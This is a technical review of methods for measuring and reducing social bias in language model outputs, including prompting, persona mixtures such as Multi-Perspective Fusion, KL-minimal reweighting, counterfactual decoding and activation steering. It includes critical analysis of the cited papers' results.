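Simply asking a model to remove bias from its answer can work well in a test. *Self-Debiasing Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Aponte and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on 15,556 questions from BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. Each question described people from two social groups and asked, for example, which student was hoping for an A. There was never enough information to tell, so the right answer was always that it can't be determined. On a scale where 0 is ideal and 1 means that every answer follows the stereotype, the model scored 0.136. When a second message told it to remove bias and answer again, the score fell to 0.023. The second attempt changed 19.5 percent of the answers from wrong to right and 4.5 percent from right to wrong.

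A model can score well on questions like these by declining to choose. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Persona Thinking for Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*, tried the same kind of follow-up message on BBQ questions whose text does contain the answer. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 60 to 83 percent on the unanswerable questions but fell from 90 to 81 percent on the answerable ones. Some of the gain therefore probably came from the model answering "unknown" more often.

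Instructions have worked less well in hiring decisions, which offer no such option. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four anti-bias instructions, from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed fairness framework, on commercial and open models. With a résumé and a simple prompt, the models treated demographic groups almost equally. When the researchers added details that a real employer might include, such as a description of company culture or a requirement to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percent in favour of Black and female candidates, even with the anti-bias instructions still in the prompt.

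Bias also appeared when the résumé gave no name and mentioned only membership of a university's alumni network. Karvonen and Marks compared two historically Black institutions, Howard and Morehouse, with Georgetown and Emory. They acknowledge that a university can signal prestige or region as well as race. The models' written reasoning contained neutral-sounding justifications, so reading it wouldn't have revealed the bias.

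In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had five models score 60 Japanese résumés under twelve male and twelve female names. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. The researchers then told the models to completely disregard the candidate's name and gender, and not to infer gender from the name. This reduced the gap by about 0.02 points, a change small enough to be chance. They tried only one wording, so another might work better. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) covers invented characters instead of job candidates, and its debiasing prompt also produced no statistically significant improvement on any dimension tested.

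Replacing the name with a placeholder removed nearly the whole gap in the Japanese test because it made the male and female versions of each prompt identical. But GPT-4o refused 42 percent of the requests with the placeholder. Hiding the university's name may likewise be the simplest way to correct bias in one-line comments on candidates, provided no other clue reveals the university, but it won't work for questions about the university itself.

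### Giving the model a persona

Persona prompts change a model's tone much more reliably than they change the gap between groups. Feng, Fang and Evans (2026), in *The Illusion of Debiasing*, told three models to act as someone with a high or low level of one of six personality traits, such as agreeableness. The models then continued sentences about people from different groups. For $K$ groups with average sentiment $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_K$, the researchers measured the gap as the average difference between pairs:

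$$\text{gap} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\mu_i - \mu_j|$$

If a cheerful persona raises every group's sentiment by the same amount, the gaps between groups don't change. This is roughly what happened, as only a small minority of the 144 combinations of model, persona and type of group showed a change in the gap that chance couldn't explain, and those changes were in both directions. With GPT-4o-mini, a highly agreeable persona narrowed the sentiment gap between racial groups by 0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1, while some other personas widened the gap between religious groups by about as much.

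These were short descriptions of personality, and Feng and colleagues note that longer ones, or personas with a name and a background, might have different effects. Even so, an employer who only asks for a kinder assistant should expect it to comment more kindly on both universities while still favoring A's graduates.

A single persona also tends to give too narrow a range of answers. Williams and colleagues point out that persona prompts miss the variety of opinion within a group. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) argues that such prompts have mixed results because a group's average judgement is easier to estimate than the spread of its members' judgements.

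Using many personas helps somewhat. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), personas built from people's values lowered the average error against real survey answers. A relatively small number of personas was enough to get most of the improvement, which matters because each one requires a separate query. The personas' answers still varied much less than people's did.

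### Merging opposed viewpoints into one answer

Multi-Persona Thinking, a method from Chen and colleagues, uses several personas to produce a single answer. The model first answers a question as a member of each of two contrasting groups, such as a grandfather and a grandson, and as a neutral member of the public. Each persona then reads all three answers and revises its own. After three rounds of revision, the model drops the personas, reads the final versions and gives one answer. The process takes thirteen calls to the model.

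On the unanswerable BBQ questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave stereotyped answers more often than counter-stereotyped ones, by 7.8 percentage points with a standard prompt and 2.8 points with Multi-Persona Thinking. A single prompt asking the model to consider both groups' perspectives increased the gap to 9.3 points. Removing the neutral persona from Multi-Persona Thinking lowered average accuracy from 89 to 78 percent and raised the bias score by a third. On the answerable questions, Multi-Persona Thinking left slightly more bias than the standard prompt but less than several alternatives.

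All these questions were multiple-choice and had a correct answer that the personas could converge on. The employer's comments have no correct answer. A discussion between personas might produce a more considered comment on one candidate, but it can't determine how often the comments on B's graduates should be positive. The method needs a target distribution to determine that.

### How Multi-Perspective Fusion works

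Suppose the employer wants 10 percent negative, 45 percent neutral and 45 percent positive comments for both universities. Two persona prompts, one optimistic and one critical, give these invented results:

| | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| University A, optimistic prompt | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| University A, critical prompt | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| University B, optimistic prompt | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
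| University B, critical prompt | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

Neither prompt produces the target on its own. But if software randomly assigns each comment a prompt, using the optimistic one for half of A's candidates and three quarters of B's, both universities get the shares the employer wanted. For B, the positive share is 0.75 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.45.

The optimistic prompt still favours A in this example. The gap closes because the model gets that prompt more often for B's candidates, so the employer equalises the outputs by instructing the model differently for each university. A mixture's rate of positive comments also can't fall outside the range of its prompts' rates, so no combination of these two prompts could make more than 55 percent of B's comments positive.

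In Multi-Perspective Fusion, or MPF, Guan and colleagues use five such prompts:

- The optimist presents challenges as exciting opportunities.
- The realist sticks to verifiable facts and statistics.
- The empathetic observer considers personal difficulties and the support people need.
- The cautious observer looks for pitfalls and unintended consequences.
- The critic questions institutions that put corporate interests above the public good.

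For each university, MPF looks for five weights $w_1, \dots, w_5$, one per perspective, that add up to 1 and make the following sum as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_w \,\|\, Q) + \lambda_{\mathrm{cal}}\, \mathrm{CE}(w) + \alpha \,\|w - u\|_2^2 + \beta \left( \frac{n_{\text{used}}}{5} + 1 - \max_i w_i \right)$$

The first term is the KL divergence of the mixture $P_w$ from the baseline $Q$, and the second is the calibration error. The third grows as the weights move away from $u$, which weights the five perspectives equally, so it discourages reliance on one perspective. The fourth has the opposite effect because it grows with the number of perspectives in use, $n_{\text{used}}$, and shrinks as the largest weight increases. The user sets $\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}$, $\lambda_{\mathrm{cal}}$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to decide how much each term counts.

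The calibration term can make a mixture look better calibrated than it is, because it uses the weighted average of the perspectives' scores. An enthusiastic answer and a hostile one can cancel out in that average, even though a user receives only one of them.

To find the weights, Guan and colleagues use a standard optimiser called sequential least squares programming. It starts from random weights, replaces the sum with a quadratic approximation near those weights, moves to the best point within the constraints, and repeats. It stops when a step improves the sum by less than a millionth, or after 1,000 steps.

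Software can use the weights in two ways. In sampled generation, it draws one perspective for each question, using the weights as probabilities, and the model answers under that prompt alone. In aggregated generation, it collects several sampled answers and a language model merges them into one balanced reply. Merging is meant to soften extreme answers from perspectives with small weights. But the weights are fitted to the separate answers, and the sum above doesn't account for how merging affects their sentiment.

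### Thirty universities

Guan and colleagues tested MPF on the X-University questions described earlier, which they made with their SAGED pipeline. Of the 30 universities, 10 ranked in the top 32 of the QS World University Rankings and 20 ranked 481st or lower. A typical question asks how people generally perceive a university's graduates. They fitted the weights on 100 questions and tested the weights on 40 others.

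The answers came from Alibaba's Qwen-turbo at temperature zero, so the distributions mostly show how sentiment varies between questions rather than between runs. The two baselines were equal treatment of all universities and the answers of a simulated recruiter.

After trying different settings, Guan and colleagues reported two versions in detail. Both gave KL divergence a weight of 0.2 and calibration error a weight of 0.8. The sampled version had $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, while the aggregated version set both to 0.5 and merged three answers. This table gives the results from the paper's appendix, along with the best of the five single prompts in each column:

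| | Equal treatment, 100 fitted questions | Equal treatment, 40 new questions | Recruiter, 100 fitted questions | Recruiter, 40 new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **KL divergence** | | | | |
| Model with no added prompt | 0.723 | 2.069 | 0.303 | 2.421 |
| Best single prompt | 0.040 | 0.119 | 0.195 | 0.334 |
| MPF, sampled | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.053 | 0.178 |
| MPF, aggregated | 0.047 | 0.068 | 0.030 | 0.128 |
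| **Calibration error** | | | | |
| Model with no added prompt | 0.214 | 0.261 | 0.214 | 0.261 |
| Best single prompt | 0.168 | 0.171 | 0.158 | 0.192 |
| MPF, sampled | 0.175 | 0.180 | 0.145 | 0.164 |
| MPF, aggregated | 0.188 | 0.203 | 0.145 | 0.161 |

On the new questions, sampled MPF reduced the KL divergence from 2.07 to 0.09 for equal treatment and from 2.42 to 0.18 for the recruiter. Calibration error fell much less, from 0.26 to 0.18 and 0.16 respectively. Together, the answers had nearly the right distribution of sentiment, but individual answers were still well off. Guan and colleagues think the remaining error probably comes from natural fluctuation in the model's responses. But that fluctuation should be fairly small at temperature zero, so another likely reason is that the perspectives and the baseline differ on which questions deserve a positive answer.

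The fall in KL divergence from 2.07 to 0.09 also looks larger than it is. For the model without an added prompt, the divergence was several times higher on the 40 new questions than on the 100 others, although this model was not fitted to either set. Its calibration error rose only from 0.21 to 0.26. The smaller set leaves more bins empty or nearly empty, which probably inflates the starting value. The final value is about as low as chance allows if each university's 40 answers go into ten bins.

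### Baselines that no person wrote

Guan and colleagues call their baselines "human-informed", but neither contains answers from people. For equal treatment, they took sentences from an article about X-University that ChatGPT wrote using GPT-4o. The article presents X-University as moderately well known and its typical graduate as an "average success story". A model that matches this baseline perfectly will treat universities equally, but in a tone set by one generated article. It will discuss graduates of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the same tone as ChatGPT's account of an average university.

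Much of the improvement may come from a change in the overall level of sentiment rather than from smaller differences between universities. Of the five single prompts, the cautious one came closest to the article and the optimistic one was furthest away, which suggests that the unprompted answers were too cheerful. Making all answers more sober would bring them closer to the baseline even if the best-known universities stayed just as far ahead of the others. Showing that the bias itself had shrunk would also require reporting the sentiment gap between universities before and after, as Feng and colleagues do for their groups.

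Guan and colleagues also used a prompt to create the recruiter, instructing the model to play a human-resources strategist at a large company who ties approval of candidates to the QS rankings and may openly disapprove of low-ranked universities. The prejudice in this baseline therefore comes from the instruction. MPF's answers follow the rankings, which confirms that the method can copy a pattern but provides no evidence about real recruiters. Someone who only wanted answers like these could use the recruiter prompt directly, without mixing.

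MPF would be more useful with a baseline that no single prompt can produce, such as comments from the employer's own recruiters. Related methods do start from human data. *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) selects personas whose answers are common among real people but rare among the other personas. It then gives each one a sampling weight based on how closely its answers match the human ones.

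### One prompt per university

In the sampled version, the optimiser gave practically all the weight to a single perspective for each of the 30 universities, with both baselines, so hardly any mixing took place. For equal treatment, Guan and colleagues' appendix shows the weights concentrating on the cautious perspective for 24 universities, although they write that this happens for all 30. Three others got only the realist, and ETH Zurich, Universiti Sains Islam Malaysia and the University of Guanajuato got only the critic.

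The settings explain why. With $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, the penalty is 1/5 + 1 − 1 = 0.2 for one perspective and 2/5 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.9 for an even mix of two. KL divergence has a weight of only 0.2, so it would have to fall by 3.5 to offset the 0.7 increase on its own.

In the example with the two universities, the even mix for A matches the target exactly, while either prompt alone has a divergence of about 0.30. Under these settings, the even mix would reduce the KL term by only 0.06. The calibration error would have to fall by 0.8 to make up the rest, more than twice the largest error Guan and colleagues report for any prompt. The optimiser would therefore select a single prompt over the mix that matches the target exactly.

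Giving a second perspective even a tiny share adds 0.2 to the penalty, because the penalty counts the perspectives in use. On the 100 fitted questions, the cautious prompt's KL divergence and calibration error together contribute only 0.142 to the sum, so even a mixture that eliminated both errors would have a higher sum than the cautious prompt alone. These are overall figures, and a single university could differ.

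The aggregated version's settings penalize mixing much less. The penalty is 0.5 for one perspective and 0.6 for an even mix of two. Most universities did get a mixture of perspectives in this version. MIT's weights for equal treatment, for example, were 59 percent cautious, 23 percent critical and smaller shares for the empathetic and realist perspectives. But the aggregated version also merges the answers, so its lower KL divergence can't be credited to mixing alone.

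Other researchers keep the weights from becoming too unequal. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026), which simulates players in economic games, keeps each persona's weight between 0.25 and 4 and moves the weights towards equality when a few observations would otherwise dominate. In one family of games, weighting reduced the error by 25 to 35 percent. Limits like these help when there is little human data, because a persona can fit a small sample by luck.

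### Did the weights help?

MPF should be compared with the best single prompt, since any user could try five prompts and keep one. For equal treatment, the cautious prompt did better than sampled MPF on the fitted questions, with a KL divergence of 0.040 against 0.091. On the new questions, MPF had the lower divergence, 0.091 against 0.119, but the cautious prompt still had the lower calibration error. With 40 questions, neither difference is large enough to show which is better.

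MPF's loss on the questions used for fitting is odd, because it could have given every university the cautious prompt. With the weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the errors of the cautious prompt add up to 0.142 and those of sampled MPF to 0.158. The optimiser probably stopped at a poor solution in some cases. Once one perspective has the largest weight, adding to that weight lowers the penalty. An optimiser that moves in small steps can then settle on whichever perspective had the largest weight at the random start, even if another would fit better. Guan and colleagues chose random starts to reduce this risk, but that may not have been enough. Scoring all five prompts for each university would have avoided the problem.

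The recruiter baseline gives better evidence for MPF. It requires different tones for different universities, which no single prompt provides. MPF had lower KL divergence and calibration error than every single prompt on both sets of questions. On the new questions, sampled MPF reached a divergence of 0.178, compared with 0.334 for the best single prompt. Sampled MPF used only one prompt per university, so this advantage comes from choosing a prompt for each university.

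The paper's tables are also inconsistent. For equal treatment on the fitted questions, the main table of the July 2025 preprint gives sampled MPF a KL divergence of 0.07 and a calibration error of 0.19, while the appendix gives 0.091 and 0.175. The version Guan and colleagues published in December keeps this discrepancy and adds another. Its main table lists the unprompted model's divergence on the fitted questions as 2.07, which is the figure for the new questions. The appendix gives 0.723 for the fitted ones, so the main table makes the improvement on them look almost three times as large as it was.

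The unprompted model's calibration error is also suspicious because it is the same for both baselines to four decimal places, 0.2142 on the fitted questions and 0.2605 on the new ones. Baselines as different as a ChatGPT article and a status-conscious recruiter are very unlikely to produce identical errors on both sets of questions. Someone may have copied the figures from one baseline to the other, in which case the improvement in calibration error is uncertain for one of them.

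### The same procedure, with or without the bias

MPF can reproduce a bias as easily as it can remove one. With the recruiter baseline and the sampled settings, MPF assigned the optimist perspective to five of the ten top-ranked universities, the realist to four and the empathetic observer to one. It assigned the cautious observer or the critic to 17 of the 20 lower-ranked universities. Graduates of the University of Tokyo would receive enthusiastic answers and graduates of Aix-Marseille would receive hostile ones, and the software would report this as a good match to the baseline.

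The weights make such a pattern easy to inspect. An auditor can see, without statistical analysis, that the critic writes every answer about one university and the optimist writes every answer about another. This is an advantage over methods that change numbers inside the model, but only if someone looks at the weights.

MPF also matches just one feature, here sentiment, and the rest of the text can change in unintended ways. In its sample answer, the critic accuses MIT of "complicity in perpetuating a system that prioritizes corporate interests over public good". In the equal-treatment test, the answers about ETH Zurich all came from the critic, while those about MIT came from the cautious perspective. The two sets might have similar sentiment scores, but a reader would learn about risks to graduates from the MIT answers and get a political attack from the ETH Zurich ones. Guan and colleagues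 acknowledge that the method can't yet align several features in sequence, and that it depends on the quality and diversity of the perspectives.

Before MPF can be used, the model has to answer every fitting question under every perspective. With 100 questions, 30 universities and five perspectives, that is 15,000 answers. After that, sampled generation needs one call per answer, the same as an ordinary prompt, while merging three answers takes four calls. The employer, with only two universities, would need far fewer fitting answers, but would have to repeat the fitting whenever the provider replaced the model.

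Sampled generation can treat similar job candidates differently, and the shares don't show this. In the example with the two prompts, a quarter of B's graduates get their comment from the critic prompt and the rest from the optimist prompt, by chance. Two people with the same degree and equally good résumés could receive very different comments. Merging several answers reduces this randomness, and using one moderate prompt for everyone avoids it. If the employer can find such a prompt and hide the university's name, a mixture may have little left to correct.

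## Steering inside the model: token probabilities and activations

Prompts change a model's output distribution only indirectly, and a mixture of prompts can't produce shares outside the range that its individual prompts produce. Someone with access to the model's calculations can change token probabilities directly or edit the activations that produce them. Ideally, the correction would meet the fairness condition and change nothing else about the text. There is an exact mathematical solution to this problem, but it is hard to apply during text generation.

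### The smallest change that meets a condition

Suppose a model writes short stories, 80 percent about men and 20 percent about women, and the target is an equal split. Many distributions would meet this condition, including one that repeats a single story about a woman in half of all replies. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) chooses the one with the lowest KL divergence from the original model, which keeps as much of the model's fluency and variety as possible.

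Let $p(y)$ be the original probability of story $y$, $q(y)$ its new probability, and $\phi(y)$ a feature that is 1 for a story about a woman and 0 otherwise. The problem is

$$\min_q \sum_y q(y) \ln \frac{q(y)}{p(y)} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_y q(y)\,\phi(y) = \mu, \quad \sum_y q(y) = 1$$

where $\mu$ is the target share, here 0.5. With one Lagrange multiplier for each condition, $\lambda$ and $\nu$, the derivative with respect to each $q(y)$ has to be zero:

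$$\ln \frac{q(y)}{p(y)} + 1 - \lambda\,\phi(y) - \nu = 0$$

Solving for $q(y)$ gives

$$q(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p(y)\, e^{\lambda \phi(y)}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every story about a woman gets the same factor, $e^{\lambda}$, and every story about a man keeps a factor of 1. If the current share of women is $s$, the factor has to be

$$e^{\lambda} = \frac{\mu\,(1-s)}{(1-\mu)\,s}$$

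For the stories, this factor is 4. The women's 0.2 becomes 0.8, the men's 0.8 stays the same, and dividing both by their total of 1.6 gives 0.5 each. The new distribution is 0.22 nats from the original. The ratio of stories about women pilots to stories about women teachers does not change.

Khalifa and colleagues use a known theorem to show that this solution is unique. Any other distribution $c$ that meets the condition is further from the original model by exactly its own divergence from $q$:

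$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(c \,\|\, p) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(c \,\|\, q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

When there are several features, or a feature is a continuous score, they find the multipliers numerically. They draw a batch of texts from the original model, weight each one by its exponential factor, and adjust the multipliers until the weighted averages reach the targets. The targets can come from any baseline, including a human one. The employer who wants 10 percent negative, 45 percent neutral and 45 percent positive comments can get the factors by dividing each target share by the current one, which gives 0.5, 0.9 and 1.5 for university B.

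### Whole replies are the easy case

Software can apply these factors to finished replies through rejection sampling, which keeps each draft with a probability equal to its factor divided by the largest factor. This requires only the text and a classifier that recognises the feature. In the example, the software keeps every story about a woman and one in four stories about a man, so it generates 2.5 drafts on average for each story it keeps. The employer would need an average of 1.5 drafts per comment for B and 2 for A.

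Every candidate needs a comment, so after rejecting a draft, the software has to write another one about the same person. If the assistant praises that person every time, redrawing changes nothing. The employer would have to fit the factors to the comments that remain after redrawing, and some targets may be impossible to meet.

The method needs more drafts when the desired feature is rare. Khalifa and colleagues used a version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, to write biographies, and 7.4 percent of them were about women. Raising that share to 50 percent takes about seven drafts per biography. If every biography must also be about a scientist, as only 1.2 percent of the model's are, the number rises to roughly 560, assuming women are equally rare among the scientists.

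*Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to reduce the computation. One is to take drafts from a prompted or further-trained model that produces the rare feature more often, and correct the factors for the difference between that model and the original. The other is to cap the factors. A lower cap lets the software accept more drafts but moves the results away from the target. The paper also gives a way to estimate how far they move.

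### Why the next word is harder

A language model chooses its first words before anyone knows whether the story will be about a woman. To sample exactly from $q$ one token at a time, the software would have to use

$$q(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\, \frac{W(y_{\le t})}{W(y_{<t})}$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text so far and $W$ is the average factor of all the stories that could follow from a given beginning. Computing $W$ exactly means adding up every possible continuation.

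Suppose 87.5 percent of the stories begin with "The surgeon" and 12.5 percent with "The nurse", and that 10 percent of the surgeons and 90 percent of the nurses are women, which makes 20 percent women overall. Giving stories about women a factor of 4 and stories about men a factor of 1 would raise that share to 50 percent. The average factor is 1.3 after "The surgeon", 3.7 after "The nurse" and 1.6 over all stories, so the exact rule multiplies the probability of "The nurse" by 3.7/1.6, raising it from 12.5 to 29 percent. Software that left the opening unchanged and only multiplied the odds of "she" by 4 at the pronoun would produce 39 percent women.

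Staying close to the original model also preserves much of its stereotype. In the example, some of the additional women in the closest distribution with equal shares come from a larger share of stories about nurses, and 97 percent of the nurses are women, compared with 31 percent of the surgeons. Avoiding this requires adding conditions on the share of women in each job and on how common the jobs are.

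Khalifa and colleagues avoided the sampling problem by training the model to approximate $q$, which raised the share of women in the biographies to about 36 percent. The methods below act during generation instead. None solves the problem exactly, and none was designed for a human baseline.

| Method | Access needed | What it moves the output towards |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual decoding | Next-token probabilities | The model's own output with the group hidden (counterfactual) |
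| Candidate scoring | Text only | What a judge model rates as fair |
| Test-time adaptation | Weights and gradients | Texts that classifiers rate as safe |
| Activation steering | Activations | The model's own output with the group changed (counterfactual) |

### Comparing with a prompt that hides the group

Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *COFT*, run the model on two prompts at every step: the original and a copy in which a neutral placeholder replaces words such as "Latino". Both runs continue from the same text so far. The software then blends the two next-token distributions:

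$$\hat p(v) \propto p_{\text{original}}(v)^{1-\gamma}\; p_{\text{masked}}(v)^{\gamma}$$

The model behaves as usual at $\gamma = 0$ and ignores the group at $\gamma = 1$. Fayyazi and colleagues mostly use values near 0.6. The blend minimizes the weighted sum of KL divergences from the two distributions, so it is also a minimal change, but it doesn't guarantee any particular share.

A filter then removes every token whose probability is below a threshold in either the blend or the masked run. In one test question, police stopped a Latino driver for a broken taillight, and the model has to identify who likely received a ticket. The answer "the Latino driver" has a probability of 0.38 with the original prompt, 0.05 with the masked one and 0.12 in the blend. The filter removes this answer because its masked probability is below the threshold of 0.06, and the most likely remaining answer is "the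 driver".

Fayyazi and colleagues set the threshold using sample texts and prove that, for texts like those in the sample, the true next token passes the filter at least 90 percent of the time. This guarantee does not limit bias, because the true next token may itself fit a stereotype. It also weakens quickly as the text gets longer. For ten tokens, the simplest lower bound on the probability that all of them pass is $1 - 10 \times 0.1$, or zero. Some of the reported figures are also hard to reconcile. At most 16 tokens can pass a threshold of 0.06, yet the filter reportedly lets through about a tenth of the vocabulary on average, which would be thousands of tokens.

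The researchers tested six open models from 2023 and 2024 on six bias datasets. With Llama 2 13B, the rate of biased decisions on BBQ fell from 0.27 to 0.14, and the gap between groups in a hiring dataset fell from 0.184 to 0.118. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell only from 47.9 to 47.5 percent, and a standard measure of fluency barely changed. On long summaries and answers, quality scores fell by 0.6 points, while the rate of toxic outputs more than halved.

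The second run roughly doubles the computation, but it can happen in parallel with the first. Generation was 10 percent slower in the main test and up to 25 percent slower in others. A busy server would have less spare capacity for the extra work.

Fayyazi and colleagues also compared several methods on Bias in Bios, a set of biographies from which a model has to guess people's occupations. They tuned COFT and activation steering to reduce bias as far as possible without losing more than 5 percent of accuracy. These are the results for Llama 2 7B:

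| | Bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.42 | 84.1% |
| Rewriting the biography neutrally | 0.28 | 82.5% |
| Activation steering | 0.15 | 79.4% |
| COFT | 0.11 | 83.2% |

The 0.28 probably reflects clues that the rewrite left in, since removing every trace of gender would have left the model nothing to discriminate on. COFT also depends on finding the right words to mask, and Fayyazi and colleagues recommend a separate detector for indirect clues such as family roles. COFT can't help when the prompt names no group. If a model invents heart patients and nearly all of them are men, the original and masked prompts are identical, so the blend changes nothing.

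*AMBEDKAR* (2025) uses a related comparison to choose between tokens. A draft model proposes several tokens, and the software picks the one whose probability changes least when a counterfactual context replaces the original.

### Scoring candidate words

In Raheem's text-only method, GPT-4o-mini scores each proposed word from 0 to 1 for fairness and fluency. Raheem compared criticism and revision with choosing the best of eight candidates and with having the model check its own word against eight written principles.

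The first test had 100 English and 100 Urdu sentences, each with a missing word. When GPT-4o-mini filled in the English ones, its average fairness score was 0.52 without correction, 0.57 with the best of eight candidates, 0.76 with self-checking and 0.92 with criticism and revision. Fluency also rose slightly. For three smaller models, choosing the best of eight slightly lowered the English scores because the candidates were nearly identical.

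A score of 0.92 is less impressive than it sounds because the same judge guided the revisions and graded the results. Revisions to a word continued until the judge scored it at least 0.8 or five attempts had failed. No human checked the scores.

The judge's scores can also skew the distribution. For a prompt about nurses looking to a new lead surgeon, the judge gave the continuation with "him" a fairness score of 0.30 and the one with "her" a score of 1.00. A model that follows this judge would make every such surgeon a woman, much as the models in AP-Bench did with chief executives. The judge scores one text at a time, without a count of how many earlier surgeons were women, so it can't steer the model toward half.

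In the second test, the models continued ten prompts by 20 words each, with a check after every word. GPT-4o-mini's fairness score rose from 0.46 to about 0.65, and its fluency stayed above 0.78. The smaller models often became incoherent, with fluency as low as 0.14. Raheem suggests that checking whole sentences might work better for them.

With criticism and revision, each word took an average of 1.08 calls to the generating model and 1.15 to the judge, so a 20-word comment takes about 45 calls instead of one. Raheem tried to save calls by first asking the generating model whether a word could be biased. That cut the judge's calls to 0.51 per word but raised the generator's to 2.21, so the total went up. Gemma 3 flagged 95 percent of all words as possibly biased, so with that model the check filtered out very few.

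### Updating the model during a story

Test-time adaptation changes some of a model's weights while it is in use. Shen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Preconditioned Test-Time Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Debiasing in Narrative Generation*, start from the same KL principle. With a bias score $b(y)$ for each text and a limit on its average, the closest distribution is

$$q(y) \propto p(y)\, e^{-\beta b(y)}, \qquad \beta \ge 0$$

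The method can't sample from this distribution directly either, so it uses an approximation. The model writes a story in four segments, and three toxicity classifiers score each segment. If the average score exceeds a threshold, the software makes ten small updates to an adapter (a small set of added weights), using texts that the classifiers rate as safe. It resets the adapter before the next prompt. To keep the updates stable, it takes smaller steps for weights that were estimated in advance to affect the output strongly.

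The updates fit the model to a few safe texts, mostly from Wikipedia and a set of template sentences about demographic groups. These texts are not samples from the reweighted distribution, so the formula motivates the method but does not guarantee that the result is close to the solution.

The measured benefit is small. On 300 prompts chosen for their toxicity, the average bias score of Qwen3-4B fell from 0.452 to 0.443, and fluency improved slightly. A more active setting lowered the score to 0.437 but made the text a little less fluent. Of three thresholds tried, two gave a higher bias score than the uncorrected model, which suggests much of the difference could be noise. In a human evaluation of 20 prompts, most annotators found bias in three of the original stories and two of the corrected ones.

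An update took 0.84 seconds, compared with more than five for standard training methods, but generation slowed from 6.6 seconds to about 10 in the timing tests. Lower overall toxicity doesn't show that the model treats groups more equally, and Shen and colleagues never compare them. They do raise a good objection to removing bias from fiction altogether, since a novelist may need a prejudiced character.

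### Changing the activations

Activation steering shifts a model's activations along a direction that corresponds to a group. In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) tested it on TabPFN, which has the same basic architecture as language models but makes predictions from tables instead of writing text. They used two datasets, one about urinary infections in young children and the other, COMPAS, about whether criminal defendants reoffend.

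The researchers changed the race in each record and measured how much the predicted probability moved. They disabled the model's 12 layers one at a time to see which contributed most to this effect, and chose the layer with the largest share, although that was only 1.6 percent. The steering vector $v$ is the difference between that layer's activations for the original and changed records. During prediction, the software adds a multiple of it:

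$$a \leftarrow a + \alpha v$$

The researchers built the changed records in two ways. The first changed only the race. In the second, a small language model also changed any other details it predicted race would have affected, which is closer to the strict meaning of counterfactual fairness. The researchers discarded the 23 to 32 percent of records made the second way that conflicted with causal relationships estimated from the data.

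There were four vectors, one for each combination of dataset and kind of record, and each was tested on both datasets. The effect of race fell in seven of the eight tests, by 0.018 to 0.154 on the probability scale. In the eighth it rose by 0.165, even though the vector was both derived from and tested on COMPAS data. Vectors from the simple changes reduced the effect more in most cases, but one of them lowered accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points, while the other kind lowered it by at most 2. Finding a vector takes some work, but adding it takes almost no extra computation.

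Most of the reduction was in the direct effect of race. The effect that passes through related features, such as prior offences, stayed about the same or grew slightly in several cases.

Closer evidence comes from models that write about images. *GGSS* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 480 photographs in which the same people appear with different perceived races and genders to find the directions along which the activations changed. It then rotates the activations away from these directions, more strongly for parts of the image that carry more information about the group. It had the lowest average bias of the methods tested on four models, and accuracy on a general test changed by at most 0.6 points. The correction applies only to the image, so it wouldn't affect bias caused by a name in a résumé.

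In *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) apply the KL principle to a model's activations. They look for the nearest distribution on which the best possible classifier would treat groups equally, however its different types of error are weighted. They have efficient algorithms for familiar distributions such as the normal, but a language model's activations may not follow one.

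### When the group matters to the answer

The main objection to masking is that the group can be relevant. Fayyazi and colleagues give the example of "The Jewish holiday begins at sundown", which no longer identifies the holiday once the software hides "Jewish". In another of their examples, the prompt says that a nurse finished his rounds and that "he prepared the reports". The uncorrected model continues with "he", while COFT steers it toward "they". They present this as a reduction in bias, but they don't mention that the prompt had already identified the nurse as a man. The correction therefore made the text less faithful to the prompt.

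Because COFT only blends the two distributions, relevant information still has some influence, but the filter can remove a word that is likely only when the group is known. Fayyazi and colleagues suggest exempting certain words from masking, or adding a hint to the placeholder, such as "(a holiday)". Their accuracy results don't settle whether masking loses relevant information, because the tests use arithmetic and school science questions, which rarely depend on anyone's group.

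Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LIDAO*, give a more general reply, which is that removing group information from every word is unnecessary. Let $a$ be the group a text mentions and $g$ its sentiment, and let $I$ be mutual information, which is zero when two things are unrelated. They prove that $I(g; a) = 0$ if, at every step,

$$I(g; y_t \mid y_{<t}) = 0 \quad \text{or} \quad I(a; y_t \mid y_{<t}) = 0$$

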